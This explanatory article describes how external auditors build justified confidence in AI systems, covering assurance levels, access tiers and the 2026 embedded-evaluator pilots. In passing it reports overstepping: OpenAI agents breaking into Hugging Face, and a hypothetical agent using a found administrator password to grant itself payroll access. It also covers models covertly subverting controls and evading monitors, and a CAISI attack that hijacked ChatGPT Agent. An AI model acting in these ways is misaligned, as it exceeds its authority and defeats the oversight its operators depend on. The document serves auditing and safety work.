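# How External Auditors Establish Justified Confidence in an AI System

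## What justified confidence means and why outsiders are asked to supply it

In an external audit of an AI system, a body independent of the company behind the system examines the system or the company. The audit ends in an opinion that others can rely on, for example a hospital thinking of buying the system or a minister who has to decide whether it endangers anyone. The auditor usually starts from a developer's claim, such as that a model could not help an amateur build a weapon, and has to work out how much confidence the claim deserves.

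Confidence in a claim is justified when it is as strong as the evidence and reasoning warrant. Checking this is different from checking whether the claim is true, because people often hold true beliefs for bad reasons. In its May review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the developer Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. Confidence can also be justified when the claim is false. An inspector who examines a bridge with all reasonable care can be justified in passing it, even if a flaw deep in the steel later brings it down.

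The quality of the reasons for a conclusion matters even when the conclusion is true. A developer who reaches the right answer by a weak method will probably use that method again on next year's model, when the answer may have changed. Readers also can't tell whether a conclusion is well founded or merely lucky unless somebody shows them the reasons.

### Assurance

The term "justified confidence" comes from engineering. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore applies to a specific claim, not to a system as a whole. The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on its value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "Our assistant is safe" does not meet this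 definition, but "Over the next year, fewer than one in 10,000 of the assistant's replies to bank customers will reveal another customer's data" comes much closer.

More evidence can increase assurance without changing the estimate. Suppose a developer estimates a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on thin evidence, and an auditor does far more work and reaches the same figure. A buyer now has a better basis for a decision, and ISO/IEC/IEEE consider the extra work often worth its cost. They add that people will demand stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system.

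In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) borrowed the phrase "justified confidence" from an earlier edition of the standard. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* says that the government must have justified confidence in the AI it develops and fields, and that without it leaders would not adopt the systems and Congress would not fund them. It poses a question for whoever has to use the machine: "In the given circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" The commissioners also thought that the testing methods used for older technology could not supply this confidence and that AI would need entirely new ones. Their advice was mostly for government agencies that would buy, test and operate the systems themselves, whereas much of the present demand for audits is on behalf of people who neither built nor bought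 the system but would be harmed if it failed.

### Verification, validation and fitness for purpose

Verification is the check that a system meets a stated specification. A smoke alarm's specification might call for a siren of 85 decibels within a set number of seconds after smoke reaches a set density, and an engineer can check the alarm against those figures with a smoke chamber and a sound meter. Validation is the check that a system is fit for the purpose it will serve. In the bedroom of a deaf man who lives alone, the alarm would fail validation because it would not wake him, even though it still meets its specification. The same alarm may be fit for the flat next door, since fitness for purpose depends on the user and the setting.

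According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, assurance can justify confidence that the system as specified meets real needs, that the system as built meets the specification, or both. Verification also has a wider sense that matters for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine the leading AI companies, uses the word to mean confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, an auditor can verify a developer's figure for the computing power used in training, even though no specification is involved.

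With general-purpose AI, validation is usually the harder of the two. A developer can list 500 requests that its chatbot must refuse, and an auditor can test them all, but nobody can list everything the public will ask. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to generalize test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

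### Models, systems and organisations

Auditors can examine a model, a system or an organisation. A model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output. A system is the model together with everything around it, including its standing instructions, the tools it can operate, and the filters on its inputs and outputs. The organisation is the company that trains the model, guards it against theft, uses it internally and decides when to release it.

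A finding about an AI model can easily fail to hold for the system built around it. A model that tends to take shortcuts does little damage if it can only write text, but the same model can wipe a database if it has a command line and a set of passwords. A system can also be safer than its model, since a filter may reliably block the dangerous answers the model would give. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from one part or from a simplified picture. They also point out that harm can arise from a model that the company never puts in any product.

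Recent events have added to the pressure for outsiders to assess the organisation as well as the system. In the summer of 2026, autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In Apollo's view, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff run it. Apollo is not a neutral source, since it was seeking the deeper access that it recommends, but whatever its motives, a test at the end of development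 can't prevent an accident that happens earlier.

One attempt to audit at this level is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over a hundred people have since signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for independent evaluators to examine serious incidents and the companies' training, deployment and oversight practices, as well as the systems themselves.

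Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step in widening an audit, from a model to a system to several systems acting together, adds more sources of variation in the result. She thinks the field has not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest case well. Testing only the model therefore gives an auditor a relatively clear answer to a narrow question, while auditing the whole company addresses the question people care about but gives a less clear answer. Good company-wide procedures also don't guarantee a good model.

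### Why the developer's word, or the customer's trial, is not enough

The developer knows the most about its model because its staff trained it and can look at every version of it. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on the developer's judgment alone, and both apply even when its staff are honest. Close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough also work for a company that gains by releasing it, and they are sometimes under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early.

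Customers can test whether a system suits their own needs. A bank knows what it wants an assistant for and can try it on its own correspondence, which makes customer testing a natural form of validation. But the bank sees only the product, not the training data or the developer's incident records, and it learns only about its own use. ISO/IEC/IEEE observe that the buyer often has the power to approve a system under a two-party contract, whereas the buyer of a finished, off-the-shelf product may have to worry about how independent the approver was. Nearly everyone who uses a leading AI model is in the same position as the off-the-shelf buyer.

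An external auditor has less at stake in the release than the developer and, if the developer permits it, sees far more than a customer. Brundage and colleagues include deep access to non-public information in their definition of an audit, and grade audits by how much the auditor accepts without verifying. One audit can also serve thousands of buyers who could not afford their own, much as standard assurance reports helped companies adopt cloud computing. There is some evidence that outsiders find problems. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American governments that found safety issues, which developers fixed before release. These cases show that outside testing can improve a model, but not how many problems the testers missed.

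Some AI developers have themselves promised to work with outsiders. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI systems did things their makers had not expected. NPR reported that the document includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company thinks a developer cannot simply publish everything and let the world judge. Some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A company has an obvious interest in withholding more than it needs to, but some information is dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how a model's defences against weapons questions work would show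 people how to defeat them.

Published material also needs expert readers. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored poorly on a test of biological weapons knowledge. Most readers will be reassured, but a biologist will ask whether the test questions measured the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of general microbiology, and the published report may not include them. System cards, the reports that accompany new models, often give few details of how developers reached their results.

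An audit doesn't end the secrecy. In November 2026 METR reported, from internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what was driving the speed-up might give other companies a roadmap. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The public got METR's conclusion but only part of the evidence for it. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic on this point, which is an improvement to the extent that METR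 is competent and independent.

### The auditors and their evidence

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR quotes. These names come up most often:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, tests what AI agents can do and reviews developers' risk assessments. It lives on donations and takes no pay for the work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.
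- Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers. Under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, examines how good a developer's own tests are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
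- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, specialises in biological risk. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it carried out the first joint government evaluation with its American counterpart, which FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* covered in November 2024.
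- Commercial firms include Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is to test models for Anthropic, and Goodfire, which will analyse OpenAI's models during training, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

What these bodies can gather varies a good deal with the access they get. The main kinds of evidence are these:

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Documents and records | What the developer planned and decided, though not whether staff carried it out |
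| Staff interviews | What the documents leave out, including problems the auditor did not know to ask about |
| Use and dialogue | How the system behaves with a knowledgeable person who follows up odd answers |
| A rerun of the developer's tests | Whether the reported results hold, or came from a quirk of wording, settings or scoring |
| Review of test design | Whether a test measures the danger in question or something easier to measure |
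| The auditor's own tests | How often the system fails on tasks that the developer did not choose |
| Attacks on safeguards | That a safeguard can fail, if an attack works; an attack that fails shows much less |
| Formal proof | That a precisely stated property holds in every case the proof covers |
| Training data, earlier versions and the model's internal workings | Where a behaviour came from, and signs of behaviour that the model's answers do not reveal |
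| Monitoring logs and incident reports | What has happened in real use, as far as anyone recorded it |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues for interviewing employees because they "help you find your blind spots". A test result can't do that for an auditor who has picked the wrong test, so interviews can be useful even if they seem less rigorous than other methods.

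The different kinds of evidence also make up for each other's gaps. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes that a review of test design cannot catch mistakes made while running the test. A rerun can catch those mistakes, but it will also repeat a badly chosen test. If a model scores 12 per cent on a set of biology questions and an auditor's rerun gives the same result, the score is sound, but the rerun doesn't show whether the score has anything to do with weapons.

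## Choosing the claim and the confidence it needs

Auditors have to settle the claim before they choose the evidence. Rerunning a biology test, for example, is worthwhile only if the claim concerns something the test measures. Auditors also have to decide how confident they need to be, because that determines how much they must check for themselves.

### Turning "the system is safe" into a claim

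The claim "the system is safe" does not specify which system, what people will use it for, which harm, how much of that harm is acceptable, over what period, or with which safeguards running. If a developer and an auditor leave any of these unspecified, they can argue afterwards about whether the claim was false.

The claim needs to give the system's version number and describe everything around the model. OpenAI explains in its advice on third-party evaluations that this set-up, which engineers call the harness, can change how well a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Brundage and colleagues describe two related problems. In "portfolio blindness", the auditor examines the company's best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal tool with wider permissions. In "configuration drift", the company loosens a filter or adds a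 tool after the audit, so customers no longer use the system the auditor examined, even though the model is identical. A precise description can't prevent either problem, but it lets a reader notice that the audit doesn't cover the system they are concerned with.

The claim must specify how the system is used, because its failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. If an agent fails once in 1,000 database repairs and never when it resets a password, its overall failure rate could be anywhere between zero and 1 in 1,000. The claim must also define the harm clearly enough that two people would classify the same log entry in the same way. It must specify the safeguards too, since a claim about a system with its filters on is very weak evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

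Without a threshold, a developer can present almost any result as reassuring. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies' published results often look strong, especially in biology and cybersecurity, but that the companies usually don't explain why they think those results indicate safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing pre-registration from the sciences, so that the auditor writes down the question, the measure and the criterion for success before seeing any results.

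Some recent assessments do start from claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders working inside AI companies should try to verify or falsify the developers' safety claims. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has four such claims, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the company's controls.
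- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

An auditor can do much more with these four claims than with "our models are aligned". The claim about internal use is probably the easiest to check, because it concerns past events that may have left records. "Strong" and "detectable" still need definitions that specify, for example, which monitor has to detect the reasoning and how often. None of the four claims has a numerical threshold, so a single attempt among millions of internal tasks would make the claim about internal use false, which may be stricter than anybody intended.

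### The invented audit

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does routine work inside its customers' computer systems. The agent installs updates, closes the accounts of people who have left and clears out old files, and it will run one million tasks a month. The company's brochure says that it "almost never does anything it shouldn't". An auditor can't test that, so the two sides negotiate a replacement:

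> From January to June 2027, version 3.1 of the agent will take a serious unauthorised action in fewer than one in a million routine customer tasks, while running with the standard permissions and with the action filter and the approval step for deletions switched on.

The auditors define a serious unauthorised action as one that the customer neither requested nor permitted, and that destroys or exposes data, changes somebody's access rights, or stops a service for more than an hour. Deleting a folder at the customer's request doesn't count, even if the customer regrets it the next day. If the agent finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to give itself access to the payroll, that is a serious unauthorised action even if it then finishes the job perfectly and nobody loses money.

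At the claimed rate, the company should see fewer than one serious unauthorised action a month on average across all its customers. A small customer that runs 1,000 tasks a month would expect to wait more than 80 years for one. The same threshold can look very strict to a buyer and fairly ordinary to the company's emergency-line staff.

The auditor can run only 10,000 test tasks because each one needs a realistic copy of a customer's system and somebody to check what the agent did. The agent completes that many tasks in about seven hours of normal work. This is far too few to measure a rate of one in a million directly.

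### How the stakes set the confidence

The one-in-a-million threshold is part of the claim and is separate from the auditor's confidence, which could be 60 per cent or 99 per cent that the rate is below that threshold. How sure the auditor needs to be depends on how bad it would be to approve a false claim compared with refusing a true one.

Suppose each task saves customers $2, which makes $2 million a month, and each serious unauthorised action costs them $1 million on average. If the claim is true, there is at most about one such action a month, and customers gain at least $1 million. Suppose that if the claim is false, the real rate is 20 in a million. The agent then saves customers $2 million a month but causes $20 million of damage, a net loss of $18 million. If the auditor refuses the claim, customers don't use the agent and neither gain nor lose.

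| Auditor's decision | Claim true (about 1 in a million) | Claim false (20 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Gain of $1 million a month | Loss of $18 million a month |
| Refuse | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

Let *p* be the probability, on the auditor's evidence, that the claim is false. The expected monthly result of approving, in millions of dollars, is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 18, which simplifies to 1 − 19*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 1/19, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor needs to be about 95 per cent confident before approving. If the auditor approved at 90 per cent confidence, customers would lose $900,000 a month on average.

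In general, the confidence an auditor needs to approve is the loss from wrongly approving divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly refusing. Suppose wrongly refusing would cost $1 million a month. If a false claim would also cost $1 million a month, the auditor could approve at anything over 50 per cent. If the customers were hospitals and power companies, and a false claim would cost $1 billion a month, the auditor would need 99.9 per cent, even for the same claim about the same agent.

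This calculation is crude. It considers only two possible failure rates, though the real rate could take any value, and the estimates of loss are usually the weakest part. If the auditor has underestimated the loss from a false claim by a factor of ten, the required confidence rises from 95 to over 99 per cent. The losses may also fall on people who gain nothing. The customer gains the $2 a task, but the exposed data may belong to patients or employees who had no say in buying the agent, and an auditor who counts only the customer's losses will require too little confidence. So the auditor probably shouldn't choose the loss figures alone. A buyer or a regulator can better judge how bad each mistake would be, and the auditor can then say whether the evidence supports the confidence required.

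### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants already have two grades of confidence for this sort of work, called reasonable assurance and limited assurance. Both are defined in ISAE 3000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report or its internal controls. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, but still enough to make the conclusion meaningful to its readers. Neither grade means certainty, and the standard attaches no percentage to either.

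If the invented audit were a limited assurance engagement, the auditor would find out how the company counts serious unauthorised actions, work out where the count is most likely to go wrong, and concentrate on those places. They would rely heavily on questioning staff and comparing figures. If something looked odd, such as customers in one country never having reported an incident, the auditor would have to investigate until they could confirm or dismiss the worry.

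For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also examine the controls behind the count and test it in much more depth. For example, they might trace several hundred tasks from customers' logs through the company's records to check whether staff classified each one correctly. They would then give an opinion that the claim is right, whereas for limited assurance they would say only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest it is wrong.

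Under ISAE 3000, an auditor should accept an engagement only if they expect to obtain the evidence that the conclusion needs. This requirement is hard to meet here, because 10,000 test tasks alone could not support reasonable assurance about a rate of one in a million. The auditor also may not begin with reasonable assurance and switch to limited assurance because the evidence runs short. They should therefore ask for customers' logs, or for a less ambitious claim, before signing the contract.

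The accountants' terms can also suggest more confidence than AI auditors can give. Financial auditors have long experience of how accounts go wrong and agreed rules for what counts as wrong. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors of the leading AI systems have no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to use. Two AI auditors could both promise reasonable assurance in good faith and do very different amounts of work.

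### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for AI, the AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how much an audit takes on trust. Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, and those at the higher two are meant to catch deliberate deception as well.

| Level | Scope and length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
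| AAL-1, limited | One system; a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices; months at least | Partial access to the model's inner workings; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
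| AAL-3, high | The whole company; several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company; continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of chips, unannounced visits, several separate audit teams | Only that nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption |

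An AAL-1 audit of the invented agent might consist of three weeks of test tasks, a reading of the company's account of its action filter and a few interviews. This could reveal an agent that misbehaves readily or a filter that plainly doesn't work, but it would not show whether staff follow the documented procedures. Such gaps limit how confident the auditor can be. Suppose the auditor accepts the company's count of past incidents, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the count hides enough failures to make the claim false. Unless other evidence reduces that doubt, the auditor can't be more than 90 per cent confident in the claim, which is less than the 95 per cent customers need.

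At AAL-2 the auditor would check more of this directly. They would rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its written release procedure with the records of what managers decided, and confirm that the agent in customers' systems is the one they examined. These checks would catch a careless count or a flattering selection of results. A company that kept a second, secret set of incident records could still fool them.

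Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best). They accept that people in some other industries wouldn't call it an audit, but think it still gives the public more than the developer's own assessment does. For the companies with the most advanced systems, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, because they think scrutiny should increase with a system's capabilities and the newest systems are the least well understood. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets.

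They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In the invented case, customers with 90 per cent confidence should turn the agent down. An audit that settled the question would clear the agent for use in nine cases out of ten, and customers would then gain at least $1 million a month, so the audit would be worth about $900,000 a month. No audit settles the question completely, so the real value is lower, but a $1 million audit that removed most of the doubt could still pay for itself within the six months.

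Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-3, the auditor must be able to rule out large secret training runs by accounting for the company's computing power so thoroughly that a hidden run would leave a gap in the records. That takes cryptographic proof of what the machines were doing and automatic monitoring that detects changes in a model's behaviour. At AAL-4, auditors would have to verify the hardware itself, and even destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from arms control, where inspectors have to assume that the other side may be cheating, and suggest that it could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but marked both dates as uncertain.

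No audit appears to have publicly claimed any level on the AAL scale since then. Auditors publish few of their reports in full, so somebody may have used the labels privately. Brundage has also founded an institute, AVERI, to promote such audits, and *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for pilot projects. In November 2026, OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, which outsiders carry out from inside a company. The AAL scale comes from a research paper rather than a standard, and nothing obliges developers or auditors to adopt it.

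The pilots at OpenAI don't fit any one level of the scale. They seem to come close to AAL-2 on a few narrow technical questions and to stay at AAL-1 or below on the company as a whole. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive relevant code, datasets and training results, and will be able to query versions of models from partway through training. That is deeper access than AAL-1 requires. But it covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and Transluce has six weeks, while AAL-2 calls for months. As thezvi points out, none of the pilots examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a large part of what an AAL-2 auditor is meant to establish.

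*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends something closer to AAL-3, the level at which an auditor would have the authority to look anywhere. Under its proposal, assessments would be continuous, with employee-like access and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would start with at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

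### The objection that levels give false precision

Critics can fairly object that the four assurance levels are not based on measurement. There are no figures for how often an AAL-2 audit reaches the wrong conclusion, or for whether it does so less often than an AAL-1 audit. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, has said that the science is too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list assumptions that tests of AI systems rely on, including that the developer has thought of every important threat, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They thought that many of these could not be well justified at the time. An auditor could have months of excellent access and spend them on a test that measures the wrong thing, and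 a higher assurance level would then make readers more likely to believe the mistaken conclusion.

The usual reply is that people misread audits more easily when there is no label. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if major risks fall outside an audit's scope, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. The White House document that AI executives signed in September calls for outside assessment but doesn't specify who is qualified to do it, so in her view two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Both could then call themselves independently audited, even if one audit involved three weeks of queries and the other a year inside the company.

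The people making this reply have something to gain. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, and the AAL proposal lists several authors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get deeper access if developers adopted the proposal. Neither Desai nor Brundage and colleagues offer evidence about how buyers read audit reports. Still, it is hard to see how a buyer could be worse off for knowing that the auditor accepted the incident count without checking it.

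That knowledge comes from the list of what the auditor did and didn't check, and the number adds little. A single grade for the whole audit would also mislead readers when the level differs between claims. In the invented case, the auditor might work at AAL-2 on whether the action filter was running in customers' systems, but at AAL-1 on the failure rate, because they had to accept the company's figures for past incidents. The auditor should therefore grade each claim separately and say beside each grade what they took on trust. They also shouldn't convert a grade into a percentage. Customers of the invented agent need 95 per cent confidence, and the scale gives no basis for saying that an AAL-2 audit would provide it.

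## Securing access and independence

Auditors have to take on trust whatever the developer doesn't let them check, so they need to negotiate access before the work starts. They also need the right to publish findings the developer doesn't like, and an income that doesn't depend on avoiding such findings.

### Kinds of access

With the least access, an auditor sends the system requests and reads its replies, as any customer could. A developer can also share the raw reasoning text that many models write before they answer, which customers usually see only in summary, if at all. It can supply versions of the system with the safeguards switched off, or let the auditor fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples). An auditor with access to the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the numbers the model computes while handling a request) can look inside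 the model as it works. From training records, internal documents and staff, an auditor can learn how the company made the model and how it uses it.

For the invented agent, which the company claims will take a serious unauthorised action in fewer than one in a million tasks, each kind of access answers a different question:

| Access | Question the auditor can answer |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Does the agent misbehave in the tasks the auditor thought to try? |
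| Raw reasoning text | When it left an administrator's password alone, had it overlooked the password or considered using it? |
| Versions without safeguards | How often does it try something that the action filter would have stopped? |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training bring out a harmful ability that it doesn't normally show? |
| Weights and activations | What happens inside the model when it misbehaves, and does the same thing happen when it seems to behave? |
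| Training records | Did training reward the agent for finishing a job by forbidden means? |
| Documents | What does the company count as an incident, and who approved version 3.1? |
| Staff | Which incidents never reached the records? |

Testing a version without safeguards can change how an auditor interprets a good result. Suppose the agent takes no serious unauthorised action in 10,000 test tasks. The auditor then switches off the filter and the approval step and repeats the tasks, and the agent takes 20 such actions. At that rate it would attempt 2,000 in a month of one million tasks, so the claim holds only if the safeguards miss fewer than one in 2,000, but the auditor has seen them stop only about 20. Without access to this version, the auditor would have attributed the good result to the agent's own behaviour and not known that the claim depended on the safeguards.

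Knowing how a system works also makes ordinary testing more productive. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to study the product's architecture, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI chose to publicise this case, so it is weak evidence of how often such access helps, but a tester with less time or knowledge could easily have stopped after concluding that the flaws were useless.

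According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave testers at UK AISI early access, internal policies, versions of its models with some protections lifted, and the reasoning text of the models that monitor for biological misuse. The testers sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

In METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, the main private evidence Anthropic supplied was existing internal material, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing material is usually the best evidence of the three, because its authors weren't writing for an auditor. Written answers are easier to use, but the company has had time to consider how they will look.

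### Why queries are not enough

When Casper, Ezell and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* in 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could mostly only query them. An auditor limited to queries can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use the results to search for an input that makes the model fail. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't display when asked. Code, training data and documents help an auditor trace a fault to its cause and work out where else it might appear.

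Casper and colleagues describe ways for a developer to give outside auditors access while protecting its most valuable asset, the model weights. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, under legal agreements, or through software that runs their analysis without releasing the weights.

In 2023, the team that became METR examined an early version of GPT-4 and concluded that it could not reliably judge the model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning.

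Access has improved since then, at least for a few auditors. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text. The debate about access has also shifted from the model to the company that builds it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators working inside the company can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Even complete access to the weights wouldn't show an auditor whether the company keeps those commitments.

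### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic set out three tiers of access for outside evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), evaluators at the first tier carry out a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and can publish only with its approval. Evaluators at the second tier get more access and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds access close to an employee's. Newer partners start at a lower tier while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and do the work. SecureBio is at the first tier, and METR is the only evaluator at the third.

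If a company can block publication of an audit, readers who see no report can't tell whether the audit went badly or never took place. The veto also gives an auditor who wants the report published a reason to soften it. If the auditor writes exactly what they would have written anyway, a favourable report is as good as it would be without the veto.

Six METR staff now have office space at Anthropic, company computers, and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company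 practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories that the company has defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what was removed.

Anthropic seems to have changed its position somewhat to reach these terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking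 approval rights over the full text of reports.

Three weeks after the announcement, METR used its publication rights in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessment whose redactions Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post, which sounds wider than the narrow categories from October. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust.

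Six people may also be too few to use the access they have. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity firm, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's six will receive as much material as an employee does while also designing their own evaluations, and Krell expects some of it to go unread. They could probably still settle a narrow question, such as whether the company's monitoring covered a particular agent in March. Their failure to find problems elsewhere would be much weaker evidence, since they may not have had time to look.

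### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's promise on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for what it called a first phase. The blogger thezvi reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo announced:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
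|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
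| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

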